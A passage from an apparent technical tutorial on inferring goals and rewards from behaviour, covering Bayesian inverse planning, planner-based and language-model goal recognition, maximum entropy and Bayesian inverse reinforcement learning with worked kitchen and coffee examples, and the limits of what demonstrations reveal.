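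The full sum can also become infinite when β is low. In this kitchen, each additional step multiplies the number of possible paths by about 3.5. At β = 1, it also multiplies the weight of each path by 0.37, which isn't enough to offset the growth in their number, so the total weight keeps increasing with path length. An observer using β = 1 has to limit the length of the paths or use the formula that takes less computation.

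### How people guess a goal from a path

Cognitive scientists have proposed Bayesian inverse planning as an account of how people understand each other. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, tested it with 99 short animations of a dot moving across a grid 17 squares wide and 9 high. They told 16 participants that the dot was an intelligent alien heading for one of three goals marked A, B and C. A wall extended up from the bottom edge, sometimes with a gap in it. The animation paused before the dot arrived, and the participants rated how likely each goal was.

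The researchers compared these ratings with the posteriors from three versions of inverse planning, all of which used the action-level Boltzmann model. In the simplest, the dot has one fixed goal. In the second, the goal can change with probability γ after each step. In the third, the dot may have a subgoal to visit on the way. They also tried a heuristic that uses only the dot's latest move.

In a second experiment, 16 people saw a longer path and judged what the dot's goal had been at an earlier point. In a third, 23 people watched up to four journeys to the same place and predicted the dot's route from a new starting point. The table gives the correlation between each model's predictions and people's judgements.

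| Task | Fixed goal | Changing goal | Subgoal | Latest move only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guess the current goal | 0.82 | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| Guess an earlier goal | 0.57 | 0.95 | 0.58 | 0.91 |
| Predict a new route | −0.03 | 0.54 | 0.96 | 0.54 |

The heuristic's 0.96 is weak evidence against inverse planning, because every model made much the same prediction on most of the animations. The models were easier to tell apart when the latest move was ambiguous but the earlier route was not. When the wall had a gap and the dot went round the wall anyway, people rated A nearly twice as likely as B, because a dot heading for B would have gone through the gap. The heuristic rated the two about equally. The detour formula, like people, rates A as more likely, because the gap shortens the best route from the start to B and going round the wall therefore counts as extra steps.

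The fixed-goal model failed when the dot appeared to change goals. After going round the wall, the dot sometimes turned clearly towards B. People immediately switched their answer to B, but the model still rated A as more likely because of the earlier steps.

In the kitchen example, suppose the person walks east to (3,0) and then steps north. If the goal is fixed, the step north cancels the evidence from the third step east, and the kettle and the sink are equally likely again. Now suppose, leaving out the fridge, that the person has a one-in-four chance of switching between these two goals after each step. Before the step north, the observer has to allow for a possible switch, which lowers the probability of the kettle from 0.88 to 0.69. The step north then raises the probability of the sink to 0.77. But an observer who allows for changes of mind also has to discount old evidence when the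 person's mind hasn't changed.

Allowing the goal to change made the model perform worse in the third experiment. If the dot always passes through the same square on its way to the goal, the changing-goal model treats each visit as a random change of goal and predicts more random changes. The subgoal model treats the visits as planned and predicts that the dot will pass through that square again. People inferred a subgoal more readily when it took the dot further out of its way, and when the dot visited the same square from several starting points. In a kitchen, someone who passes the window on the way from the door to the kettle may just be taking a curved route, but if they also go there on the way from the fridge and from the sink, they probably want to look out.

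Baker and colleagues gave complicated goals a lower prior so that subgoals would not be used to explain every stray step. A subgoal has to explain enough of the path to outweigh its lower prior. They also calculated how probable each experiment's animations were under each model. In each experiment, the model that made the animations most probable also best matched people's judgements. An observer with several recordings can use the same calculation to choose between models with fixed goals, changing goals and subgoals.

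These correlations measure agreement with human observers rather than accuracy, because the experimenters drew the paths and the dots had no real goals to infer. The researchers also chose β and γ to fit the participants' answers, and an observer in a real kitchen would have no such answers to use. The best value of γ rose from 0.25 in the first experiment to 0.65 in the second.

### Plans that involve a body

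Many tasks depend on how a person moves their arms, which a dot can't represent. Shah, Saeed and colleagues (2026), in *A computational framework for understanding embodied plans*, replaced the dot with a simulated body. Their model computes which object to move, how the limbs would move it, and how gravity would then affect everything nearby. The probability of a plan falls exponentially with the kinetic energy of its movements, whereas in the path-level model it falls exponentially with the number of steps.

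In one experiment, 60 participants saw someone start to rearrange a stack of blocks and judged which of two final arrangements the person was aiming for. They also judged which of two opening moves would lead to a given arrangement. The model's output correlated with their judgments at 0.88. In one pair of trials, participants clearly favoured one arrangement when the person picked up a single block, but had no preference when the person used both hands. The model reproduced this pattern, which a model that treats the person as a point on a grid could not do because it doesn't represent hands.

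In two further experiments, each with 60 people, participants judged whether someone had used one hand or two and how hard an obstacle course would be to cross. The model's correlations with their judgements were 0.93 and 0.91. These judgements concern plans rather than goals, but they test the same cost calculation. The model matched people better than a version without physics, several simple heuristics and OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.0 did. But the goal questions always came with two possible answers, so the experiments provide little evidence about how to infer a goal when nobody has listed the options.

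### Recognising goals with a planner

Adding up paths is practical for 25 squares, but not for a kitchen with dozens of movable objects. Researchers in automated planning call the problem of inferring a goal from part of a demonstration *goal recognition* or *plan recognition*. They long relied mostly on handwritten libraries of plans, which are tedious to produce and may be incomplete, as the survey *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (2017) notes. In 2009, Miquel Ramírez and Hector Geffner proposed using a planner instead, which is a program that searches for an efficient sequence of actions leading to a given goal.

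*Heuristics for Planning, Plan Recognition and Parsing* (2016) restates their original rule, which keeps every goal that has an optimal plan compatible with the observed actions. This is the perfect-optimality model again, with the same intolerance of wasted steps. Ramírez and Geffner (2010), in *Probabilistic Plan Recognition Using Off-the-Shelf Classical Planners*, replaced the rule with probabilities. For each goal, the planner finds the cheapest plan that includes the observed actions and the cheapest plan that doesn't. The difference between the two costs is

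Δ(g) = cost with the observed actions − cost without them

If complying with the observations and not complying are the two options in a Boltzmann choice, the likelihood is 1 / (1 + exp(βΔ)).

In the kitchen, after two steps east, the lowest-cost plan for the kettle that includes those steps has a cost of 4, and the lowest-cost plan that avoids them has a cost of 6, so Δ is −2. For the sink, both costs are 6 and Δ is 0. For the fridge, the costs are 8 and 4, and Δ is 4. With β at 1, the likelihoods are 0.88, 0.50 and 0.02, and the posteriors are 0.63 for the kettle, 0.36 for the sink and 0.01 for the fridge. The calculation breaks the tie between the kettle and the sink because avoiding the two steps raises the cost of reaching the kettle but not the sink.

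This approach requires solving two planning problems per goal, as *Temporally Extended Goal Recognition in Fully Observable Non-Deterministic Domain Models* (2023) points out, so 20 candidate goals take 40 runs of the planner. Classical planners also have no built-in way to require a given sequence of actions. *Investigating the Combination of Planning-Based and Data-Driven Methods for Goal Recognition* (2023) explains that each problem first has to be translated into a form the planner can handle.

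One way to save time is to use the detour formula, which *Imagination-Augmented Deep Learning for Goal Recognition* (2020) attributes to Masters and Sardiña and describes as needing only the first and last observations. Another is to use a faster planner that finds good plans instead of optimal ones, which gives approximate probabilities.

A third method avoids running a planner during recognition by using *landmarks*, which are actions that every plan for a goal must include. Anyone who wants a full kettle on the stove has to pick up the kettle and run the tap. The observer lists each goal's landmarks in advance and scores the goal by the fraction of its landmarks the person has completed.

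All of these methods assume that people follow the shortest or otherwise optimal plan, but people also act out of habit. *GRAIL* (Elhadad, Meneguzzi and Mirsky, 2026) describes a person who lives equally far from a grocery store and a workplace. Two equally short routes lead to the store, and this person always takes the one through a park to the north. When they set off east, a recogniser based on optimal plans rates the store and the workplace as about equally likely, although anyone who knew the person's habit would say they were going to work.

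GRAIL replaces the planner with a separate policy for each goal, learned from earlier demonstrations of people or machines pursuing it. The observer then checks which policy best predicts the new actions. The researchers tested it on simulated agents and measured success by the F1 score, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1. When the agents in a small grid world had a fixed preference for certain routes, GRAIL was nearly perfect, while a method based on learned optimal behaviour scored between 0.3 and 0.5. The gain was 0.1 to 0.3 when the agents acted suboptimally. When they acted optimally, GRAIL had little or no advantage. It also needs examples of every goal in advance, which an observer watching a stranger won't have. (A later section covers people whose plans fail altogether.)

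### What language and video models add

The methods so far require someone to write the list of goals, and the planner-based ones also need a formal description of the kitchen. Language and video models can instead work from a sentence or a video. Researchers have used them to propose goals, to estimate likelihoods, and to do the whole inference in one step, and the results have varied considerably.

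Models are much better at choosing a goal from a list than at producing one. *Benchmarking Egocentric Multimodal Goal Inference for Assistive Wearable Agents* (2025), from Meta, tested whether models could tell what a wearer of smart glasses wanted help with. On multiple-choice questions, the best model scored 84 per cent and people scored 93 per cent. When the models had to produce goals themselves, larger models did better than smaller ones, but the goals they produced were relevant only 55 per cent of the time.

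*IntentVLM* (Rahimi, Grislain and colleagues, 2026) infers goals in two steps. One video-language model proposes up to five goals, and another picks the one that best fits the video. On the test questions of IntentQA, a set of videos with questions about people's intentions, the second model scored 85 per cent, compared with 78 per cent for humans. But each question came with five possible answers, so this result does not measure the quality of the first model's proposals.

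Without those answers, the results were much weaker. On ROUGE-1, which measures how many words an answer shares with the reference answer, the complete system scored about 19 out of 100 on the test set. That was 6 points better than a model trained to answer directly, but no better than the same model with no special training, which scored about 20. ROUGE-1 can miss similarities in meaning, since "make tea" and "prepare a hot drink" share no words. But the model with no special training also scored higher on a measure of similarity in meaning, by 41 to 35.

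The list of candidate goals can also grow during the task. *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2025) describes an earlier method called GOOD, which infers goals from conversation. For each candidate goal, a language model simulates a user with that goal to estimate the likelihood of what the real user said. GOOD then updates the probability of each goal by Bayes' rule, drops some goals and adds others.

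If the model adds a goal after the person has walked to (3,0), it can propose "stand at (3,0)", which fits perfectly because it was based on that walk. The observer should give a new goal the prior it would have had before the walk began, and score it on every step, including those before it was added.

Mangalindan, Gokhale and colleagues (2026), in *Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human–Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals*, used a language model to estimate likelihoods in a building game. A person and a robot assembled coloured pieces together, each knowing only what the finished structure should look like from their own side. For each of four views the person might have been given, the language model predicted what the person would do and compared the prediction with what they had done. This comparison supplied the likelihood for Bayes' rule, so no planner had to solve the game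 for every candidate view.

The average probability of the correct view started at 0.25 and rose after each of two updates. Teams needed 5.2 steps on average, compared with 6.4 when the robot did not estimate the person's goal. Only five people took part, all graduate students, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

The simplest approach is to give a language model the candidate goals and the observed actions and ask how probable each goal is. *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models* (Gusmão, Oren and colleagues, 2026) tested this on four kinds of planning problem, including stacking blocks and delivering packages, and compared the models with a landmark method. It counted an answer as correct if the recogniser ranked the true goal first, even if other goals tied with it.

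| Recogniser | Correct with 10% of actions observed | Correct with all actions observed |
|---|---|---|
| Landmark method | 44.8% | 98.8% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 67.3% | 96.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 47.3% | 78.5% |
| GPT-4o | 44.3% | 44.8% |
| Qwen 3.5-9B | 3.0% | 24.5% |

GPT-OSS-20B led at 10 per cent, but it named 4.9 goals on average, compared with 1.3 for the landmark method. After adjusting for the number of goals named, the landmark method led by 39 per cent to 28 per cent.

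GPT-4o's scores are more worrying because they barely changed when it had ten times as much evidence. This suggests that it was guessing from what people usually do in such settings and largely ignoring what this agent had done. Gusmão and colleagues also found explanations that contradicted the accompanying probabilities, overconfidence after a few actions, and a tendency to neglect goals in the middle of the list. In one case, GPT-5.4 was given every action and still got the final stack of ten blocks wrong.

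Some of this may be due to the test. The prompt asked for the probabilities before the explanation, so a model that didn't reason before responding had to give them without working through the problem. Although small, GPT-OSS-20B produced roughly 7,000 to 11,000 tokens (pieces of text) per problem, compared with about 1,200 for GPT-5.4, and the extra reasoning probably explains much of its lead. OpenAI has also released stronger models since. The researchers suggest asking for the reasoning first and training models to update a description of the scene after every action.

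Until someone shows that this works, it makes sense to use a language model to suggest goals and ordinary calculation to weigh the evidence. A computer can easily multiply likelihoods step by step, and the order of the list doesn't affect the result. But the calculation needs costs or landmarks, and someone still has to supply them for a film of a real kitchen.

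## Learning reward weights from complete demonstrations

The goal calculations so far assumed that the reward for each step was known. Recordings of people finishing a task reveal the goal, so an observer can use them to estimate these rewards. The observer lists the features that might matter and finds the weights that best explain the routes people took.

Suppose a person carries a cup of coffee across a room with an open laptop on the floor. The route over the laptop takes six steps and the route around it takes eight. In ten trips, the person goes around nine times. The two features are the number of steps and the number of times the coffee passes over the laptop. The person averages 7.8 steps and 0.1 crossings per trip, and these averages are the person's *feature counts*.

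### Matching the feature counts

As the first section noted, Abbeel and Ng's algorithm can perform close to an expert without recovering the expert's reward. It does this by matching feature counts. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, a policy's expected reward depends only on its feature counts:

expected reward = θ_step × average steps + θ_laptop × average crossings

If the penalty is 1 per step and 10 per crossing, the person's average score is −8.8. If the penalty per crossing is 100 instead, the person's average score is −17.8. A robot that also averages 7.8 steps and 0.1 crossings matches the person's score in both cases, so it doesn't need to identify the correct crossing penalty.

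The match can also be approximate. Let μ be the robot's list of feature counts and μ_E the person's, with later steps discounted if the task uses a discount factor. Then

|θ·μ − θ·μ_E| ≤ ‖θ‖ ‖μ − μ_E‖ ≤ ε

as long as the two lists are within a distance ε of each other and the weights, treated as a vector, have a length of at most 1.

The algorithm starts with an arbitrary policy. It finds the weights under which the person outscores every policy found so far by the largest margin, computes the best policy for those weights, and adds that policy to its collection. It repeats this until that margin is at most ε. Then, whatever the true weights are, at least one policy in the collection comes within ε of the person's score. A designer can inspect the collection and pick a policy, or have the robot choose one at random before each trip. In the coffee example, a robot that went around nine times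 as often as it stepped over would match the person's counts exactly.

This procedure uses the weights only to find a useful next policy, and Abbeel and Ng say their theory guarantees nothing about them. The learned policies can still imitate the demonstrator, as their driving experiment shows. One of the two researchers drove a simulated car for two minutes in each of five styles, including a "nice" style that avoided collisions and a "nasty" one that hit as many cars as possible. The algorithm used 15 features, for the car's lane and its distance from the nearest car, and it reproduced every style qualitatively. In the nice style, both the driver and the learned policy spent 60 per cent of the time in the right lane.

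The weights mostly looked sensible too. The nice driver preferred the middle lane to the left one, but the learned weights for the two lanes were almost identical, at 0.0078 and 0.0077. Another driving style was to stay in the middle lane and ignore all other cars, and its learned weights included a small reward for collisions.

Abbeel and Ng also calculated how many demonstrations are enough to guarantee a given performance. With two features and a discount factor of 0.9, the total reward can't exceed 10, and by their formula about 1,750 demonstrations are enough to be 95 per cent sure of coming within 1 of the person's score. That figure is for the worst case. In their tests on a simulated grid, a few demonstrations were enough to get close to the expert, and methods that copied the expert's actions needed far more.

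The guarantee depends on what the features record and how they are scaled. If the person is also avoiding a sleeping cat, and no feature records the cat, a robot can match both counts while stepping on the cat every time. *Apprenticeship Learning using Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Gradient Methods* (2012) argues that the guarantee holds only if the features have the same scale in the algorithm as in the true reward. For example, if a feature records distance in kilometres, a 50-metre detour is a mismatch of only 0.05, and the algorithm may stop before correcting it.

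Even with the right features, a model can match a person's feature counts without behaving like that person. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Navigate Like a Cabbie*, imagine a driver who covers 136.3 miles of interstate and crosses 12 bridges in a month. A model could match those totals by avoiding interstates and bridges on every trip but one, and spending that trip driving in circles on the interstate. If the driver cared only about miles and bridges, this behavior would be just as good as the driver's own, but it would predict what the driver will do tomorrow very poorly.

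### Maximum entropy, step by step

Maximum entropy IRL avoids the circling driver by using the path-level model from an earlier section, which is the most even distribution over paths that still matches the counts. With β absorbed into the weights,

P(path) = exp(θ·f(path)) / Z(θ)

where f(path) is the path's list of feature counts and Z(θ) is the sum of exp(θ·f) over all the paths the person could have taken. The observer then looks for the weights that make the recorded paths most probable. The log-likelihood of one recorded path is

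log P(path) = θ·f(path) − log Z(θ)

To see which way to adjust the weights, take the derivative. The first term gives the path's own feature counts. The derivative of log Z is the average count over all paths, weighted by their current probabilities. Averaged over the demonstrations, the gradient is therefore

gradient = observed feature counts − expected feature counts

If people cross the laptop less often than the current weights predict, the laptop's weight goes down. The observer moves each weight a little in the direction of its gradient, recalculates the expected counts, and repeats until they match the observed counts. Abbeel and Ng's guarantee then applies here too. When the result of every action is certain, the log-likelihood has no local maxima below the global maximum where the search could get stuck.

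Computing the expected counts is the hard part, because the number of paths grows exponentially with their length. On a floor of 25 squares with four possible moves, there are up to 65,536 sequences of eight moves. Ziebart and colleagues avoid listing them by making two passes over the states.

The *backward pass* works back from the goal to find each state's Z (the total weight of all paths from there to the goal), as in the previous section, except that the cost of an action now depends on the weights:

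Z(goal) = 1, and Z(s) = Σ exp(θ·f(s, a)) Z(s′)

The sum runs over the actions a available in s, and s′ is the state that each leads to. An action's share of this sum is its probability:

P(a|s) = exp(θ·f(s, a)) Z(s′) / Z(s)

The *forward pass* starts with a probability of 1 at the starting state and spreads it out using those action probabilities. If D_t(s) is the chance of being in state s after t steps, then D_{t+1}(s′) is the sum of D_t(s) P(a|s) over every state and action that lead to s′. Adding up D_t(s) P(a|s) over time gives the expected number of times each action is taken in each state under the model, and multiplying by the features gives the expected feature counts. On the 25-square floor, each pass over eight steps takes about 800 small calculations.

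### The coffee and the laptop

For the coffee example, assume the two routes are the only options. With both weights at zero, the model gives each route a probability of one half, so the expected counts are 7 steps and 0.5 crossings. The person averages 7.8 steps and 0.1 crossings. The gradient is therefore +0.8 for steps and −0.4 for crossings, and the first update makes the weight on steps positive, so walking becomes slightly attractive.

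Every later update has the same proportions. Going around adds two steps and removes one crossing, so the step weight always rises twice as fast as the laptop weight falls. The search stops when the model gives the longer route a probability of 0.9, which requires

2θ_step − θ_laptop = ln 9 ≈ 2.20

The learned weights are about +0.88 per step and −0.44 for the laptop. They reproduce the ten trials perfectly, but they imply that the person likes walking. If the laptop were gone, the model would predict that the person takes the eight-step route 85 per cent of the time, even though there would no longer be a reason to take it.

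The calculation is correct, but any pair of weights that satisfies the equation fits equally well, such as 0 and −2.20 or −1 and −4.20. These pairs form a line, and gradient ascent stops at the point on it closest to where it started. A penalty on large weights, the usual protection against overfitting, doesn't help here because it also favours weights near zero.

Walking with hot coffee is rarely a pleasure, so we might require steps to have a positive cost. In *Navigate Like a Cabbie*, Ziebart and colleagues use an update rule that multiplies each cost by a positive number, so a cost that starts positive stays positive. If both costs start at 1, the rule ends at about 0.16 per step and 2.51 for the laptop. The signs are now plausible, but a crossing is as bad as about 16 steps, and the ten trials don't support that figure over any other on the line.

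More trials in the same room wouldn't help either, but trials in a different room would. Suppose that in a second layout, the route over the laptop still takes six steps but the way around takes 12, and the person goes around half the time. Six extra steps must then be as bad as one crossing. In the first layout, going around added only two steps, so it was better than crossing by the equivalent of four steps. That advantage has to equal 2.20, so the weights are −0.55 for each step and −3.30 for crossing the laptop.

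In a third layout where the detour takes ten steps, the original weights predict that the person will go around 98 per cent of the time, while the new ones predict 75 per cent. The new weights are still rough estimates. If the person had gone around in four or six of the ten trials in the second layout instead of five, the laptop would have come out as equivalent to 5.4 or 6.9 steps respectively.

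### Twenty-five taxi drivers

Roads offer far more variety than one room with a laptop, and drivers often don't take the fastest route. Ziebart and colleagues cite earlier research in which only 35 per cent of 2,517 routes taken by 102 drivers were the fastest according to a commercial route planner.

To learn what trade-offs drivers were making, Ziebart and colleagues collected GPS data from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh over 12 weeks. The drivers had between one month and 40 years of experience. The data covered more than 100,000 miles and 3,000 hours of driving on a network of over 300,000 road segments. The researchers matched the GPS positions to roads and split the data wherever a taxi stopped for long enough, which gave about 13,000 trips. They discarded roughly 30 per cent of these as too short, too noisy or too circular.

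They reported the results in two 2008 papers, dividing the trips differently in each. In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, they trained on 20 per cent of the trips and tested on the other 7,403. Each method predicted a trip's route from its start and destination.

| Method | Distance shared with the actual route | Routes at least 90% the same |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72.4% | 43.1% |
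| Maximum margin planning | 75.3% | 46.6% |
| Action-level model, most likely route | 77.3% | 50.4% |
| Action-level model, lowest-cost route | 77.7% | 50.8% |
| Maximum entropy | 78.8% | 53.0% |

*Maximum margin planning* looks for weights that make the driver's route better than every alternative by a clear margin, which is difficult when drivers make mistakes. The maximum entropy model outperformed the action-level model by more when estimating probabilities than when predicting a single route. It gave the actual routes almost three times as much probability, on a geometric average. For an observer who needs to weigh several possible explanations, accurate probabilities matter more than predicting the most likely route.

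For *Navigate Like a Cabbie*, Ziebart and colleagues trained on 80 per cent of the trips and tested on the remaining 20 per cent. They also added features for the time of day, the day of the week and live traffic reports, and a separate feature for each road segment. The maximum entropy model's routes now matched the actual routes for 82.6 per cent of the distance, and 61.0 per cent of them matched for at least 90 per cent of the distance. The figures for a *Markov model*, which predicts each turn from how often drivers made it before, were 62.5 and 30.1 per cent.

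The scores of 78.8 and 82.6 per cent come from different test sets, but the fastest-route method scored 72.4 per cent on one and 72.5 on the other, which suggests the two sets were about equally hard. The extra training data and features probably explain most of the improvement. Adding traffic and time features raised the model's accuracy at predicting single turns from 91.0 to 93.2 per cent across 55,725 decisions at intersections. The best Markov model was right 86.2 per cent of the time on the same decisions.

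The researchers then hid the destination of each of 1,881 withheld routes and inferred it from part of the trip, using Bayes' rule with the learned costs. The table gives the average distance in kilometres between the predicted and actual destinations.

| Share of trip observed | 10% | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum entropy | 6.70 | 5.81 | 5.01 | 4.70 | 3.98 | 3.32 |
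| Predestination | 8.69 | 7.27 | 5.28 | 4.46 | 3.95 | 3.69 |
| Markov model | 9.31 | 8.50 | 7.91 | 7.58 | 7.09 | 6.74 |

Predestination is an earlier system that divides the map into a grid and assumes drivers cross it efficiently. Its figures are for an 80-by-80 grid. A coarser grid cut its error with 10 per cent of the trip observed to 7.74 km, which was still worse than the maximum entropy model. So learned costs helped most at the beginning of a trip, when the route so far ruled out few destinations. By the middle, assuming only that drivers travel efficiently worked just as well.

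The recorded trips averaged roughly 12 km, so with 90 per cent of the trip complete the taxi usually had little more than a kilometre to go, yet the error was 3.32 km. The error could be this large because none of the methods had information about how much of the trip was over, and a taxi about to stop looks much like one passing through.

The maximum entropy predictions in the table average over all possible destinations. When the researchers used only the most probable destination, the error at 10 per cent rose to 11.18 km. Early in a task, then, an observer should keep the whole distribution instead of committing to the most probable goal.

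Taxis are also an odd case for inferring goals because the passenger usually chooses the destination while the driver chooses the route, so the goal and the trade-offs belong to different people. The weights also describe the 25 drivers as a group, and pooled weights can predict a group's choices well without describing any individual driver. In a survey of 21 students who drove regularly in the city, no more than eight agreed on the best route between two familiar places, and most changed their answer with the time of day or the weather.

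### Keeping more than one answer

Maximum entropy IRL gives a distribution over paths but only one set of weights. (Gammelli and colleagues describe it as finding a distribution over reward functions, but their formula is for paths.) After the first coffee layout, it gave only +0.88 and −0.44, and did not show that −1 and −4.20 fitted just as well.

*Bayesian IRL*, which Ramachandran and Amir introduced in 2007, keeps a probability for every reward function:

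P(R | demonstrations) ∝ P(demonstrations | R) P(R)

The likelihood is usually the product of the probabilities that the action-level Boltzmann model gives to the recorded actions. The prior P(R) can include the observer's belief that people seldom enjoy extra steps. For example, suppose four pairs of weights fit the first coffee layout equally well and have equal priors, and the person goes around in five of ten trials in the second layout. The route has only one fork, so the action-level and path-level models agree, and the earlier formula gives the likelihoods.

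| Weight per step | Weight for the laptop | Probability after first layout | Probability after both |
|---|---|---|---|
| +0.88 | −0.44 | 25% | less than 0.1% |
| 0 | −2.20 | 25% | 0.6% |
| −0.55 | −3.30 | 25% | 96.8% |
| −1 | −4.20 | 25% | 2.6% |

After the first layout, an observer using these probabilities would know not to rely on any one pair. The 96.8 per cent is too high because the list is so short. If the list had more closely spaced values, much of that probability would go to neighbouring values such as −0.50 and −0.60.

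Real problems have too many possible rewards to list, so most Bayesian methods draw samples using *Markov chain Monte Carlo*. The program makes a small random change to the current reward, then accepts or rejects the change based on how it affects the posterior probability. Over many repetitions, it samples each region of rewards in proportion to that region's probability. The observer can keep all the samples or summarise them. *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) summarises them with either the mean reward or the most probable one.

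The original sampling method has to solve the MDP again for each new reward, which limits it to small problems. *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reduces the work by sampling the values of actions instead. Finding the best actions for a given reward takes a lot of planning, but going the other way takes one line:

R(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γ E[max Q(s′, a′)]

An action's reward is its total value minus the discounted value of what follows. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues, 2026) uses the same shortcut but replaces sampling with a neural network that outputs an approximate distribution directly. The method is the first in Bayesian IRL to have learned from raw pixels, in two Atari games.

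They tested its uncertainty estimates on 100 small grid worlds, each with five demonstrations of five steps. A well-calibrated method's 90 per cent intervals should contain the true reward 90 per cent of the time. Their method's intervals contained it in 90.1 per cent of states, compared with 88.8 per cent for the 2024 sampler and 52.1 per cent for an earlier fast method. The demonstrators were simulated agents that followed the Boltzmann model, which the method assumes. The intervals could be far too narrow for a real person who deviates from that model.

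### Neural rewards and adversarial training

In all the coffee calculations, someone had to choose steps and laptop crossings as features. A neural network can learn its own features, but the sum Z over all paths then becomes hard to compute for a robot arm, because the arm moves through a continuous space whose states can't be listed.

*Guided cost learning*, which Chelsea Finn, Sergey Levine and Pieter Abbeel introduced in 2016, estimates Z from samples. A policy q generates N paths, and the method divides the exponential reward of each by the probability that q would generate it:

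Z ≈ (1/N) Σ exp(R(path)) / q(path)

The coffee example shows why the choice of q matters. With weights of −0.55 and −3.30, the exponential of the reward is about 0.0123 for going around and 0.00137 for crossing, so Z is 0.0137. If q picks the two routes equally often, a single sample gives an estimate of either 0.025 or 0.0027. If q goes around nine times in ten, either route gives an estimate of 0.0137, so one sample is enough. The best sampler is therefore a policy whose behaviour matches the probabilities implied by the current reward. Guided cost learning alternates between adjusting the reward and training q to match those probabilities, so the sampler improves along with the reward. At the end of training, q is also a working policy for the task.

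*Adversarial* methods carry out this alternation by training two networks against each other. The *discriminator* learns to distinguish the demonstrator's actions from the learner's, and the learner's policy is rewarded for actions that the discriminator classifies as the demonstrator's. *Generative adversarial imitation learning* (GAIL) produces a policy but not a usable reward, because once the learner's behaviour is indistinguishable from the demonstrator's, the discriminator gives every action a probability of one half, which contains no information about the objective. This is sufficient when only the policy is needed. *Modeling Human Driving Behavior through Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* uses the approach to build simulated human drivers for testing the safety of autonomous vehicles.

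*Adversarial IRL*, the 2018 method by Fu, Luo and Levine, changes the discriminator so that a reward survives the training. The discriminator has to calculate its answer as

D(s, a, s′) = exp(F) / (exp(F) + π(a|s)), where F = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s)

Here π(a|s) is the probability that the learner's current policy takes action a in state s. A classifier of this form can output one half only if exp(F) equals that probability, so F must contain information about what makes the action good. F has two parts, g and h. The function h can account for the advantage of being in a promising position, such as next to the goal, which depends on how this particular environment works. This leaves g to represent what the demonstrator was trying to achieve.

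Fu and colleagues tested whether g was useful after the environment changed. Besides the ant with two disabled legs described earlier, they used a maze in which the gap in a wall moved to the other side. A policy copied from the demonstrations still went toward the gap's old position, but a new policy trained on the learned reward found the new gap. The reward had to depend on the state alone for this to work, because a reward that depends on actions can include the old directions ("go left here") as if they were part of the goal.

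These tests are encouraging, but both were run in simulation with artificial demonstrators, and each changed one thing at a time. A network that receives only states can still learn to reward a coincidental feature of the demonstrations. For example, if every demonstration happened to end beside a red chair, the network may well learn to reward being near red chairs.

### Who infers rewards today?

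Reward inference has its clearest practical successes in navigation and driving. Bajgar and colleagues list robotics, route-finding in Google Maps, and autonomous vehicles in heavy traffic on real roads. They object that this work generally learns a single reward without measuring its uncertainty. In these uses, the goal is usually known in advance and the same trade-offs recur across many routes. These conditions are close to ideal for the methods in this section, because each new trip is like another layout of the room with the laptop.

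Much recent work on robots that handle objects does not learn a reward. Gammelli and colleagues describe *vision-language-action models*, which take in images and instructions and output motor commands or high-level actions. Developers typically train them on large collections of images and text, then fine-tune them on recordings of robots. This approach avoids repeatedly solving a planning problem and needs no list of features.

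Imitation learning can also include goals without inferring a reward. In *goal-conditioned* imitation, the training program labels each recording with an outcome, such as its final state, and the policy learns which actions led to that outcome. At run time, someone specifies the outcome they want. Failed attempts are still useful as demonstrations of the outcomes they reached. If a person tries to fill a kettle but it ends up on the floor, the recording can be used to teach the policy how to put a kettle on the floor.

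There is more reason to learn a reward when recordings are scarce or when the robot has a different body from the demonstrator. A person's best way of lifting a kettle may be useless to a robot with one arm, but the value of a full kettle still applies. With enough recordings from the same setting, the advantage can disappear. In Bajgar and colleagues' tests on a lunar landing game and a simulated highway, their method needed fewer demonstrations than the others to reach the expert's level, but all of the methods reached it, including plain behaviour cloning. On the Atari game Pong, with 20 demonstrations, behaviour cloning scored 19.1 and their method 19.7. The gap was wider on Space Invaders, where behaviour cloning scored 597 and their method 701, but IQ-Learn, an imitation method that learns the values of actions without a distribution over rewards, scored highest, at 740.

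A cloned policy has no separate goal to inspect, so it makes sense to infer a reward when the aim is to learn what a person is trying to achieve, even if imitation would produce equally good behaviour.

Developers of language models use both imitation and learned rewards, but they mostly don't infer the rewards from demonstrations. They first train a model to reproduce example answers, which is behaviour cloning with words as actions. They then commonly show people two answers to the same question and ask which is better. A *reward model* learns to predict these choices using

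P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(R(B) − R(A)))

If a rater prefers answer A to answer B in nine of ten comparisons, the inferred reward for A is 2.20 higher than for B. The calculation is the same as in the coffee example, where the person took the longer route around the laptop on nine trips in ten and its total reward came out 2.20 higher. To learn from a demonstration, maximum entropy IRL has to weigh the person's answer against everything they could have written, and a 50-word answer from a vocabulary of 10,000 words has 10²⁰⁰ possible versions. With a comparison, the only alternative to weigh is the other answer. Comparisons also let people judge answers that they couldn't have written themselves.

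Comparisons still need to include pairs in which the more accurate answer is shorter. If the more accurate answer is always the longer one, a reward model can fit all the ratings by rewarding only length.

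## What demonstrations leave undetermined

Observing more trips through the same room couldn't show how much the coffee carrier minded passing over the laptop, because a line of weights fitted the trips equally well. Almost every IRL problem has this difficulty. Even an observer who knows exactly what the person would do in every state will usually find many reward functions that explain the behaviour perfectly. Researchers call this *partial identifiability*, and Rawat and Rust count it among the foundational challenges that economics and machine learning share.

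### Which rewards make a policy optimal?

In *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ng and Russell worked out which rewards are compatible with a fully known policy. They assumed that the policy is optimal and that the reward depends only on the state. If we relabel the actions so that the person's choice is called a₁ in every state, the policy is optimal if and only if

(P_a₁ − P_a)(I − γP_a₁)⁻¹R ≥ 0 for every other action a

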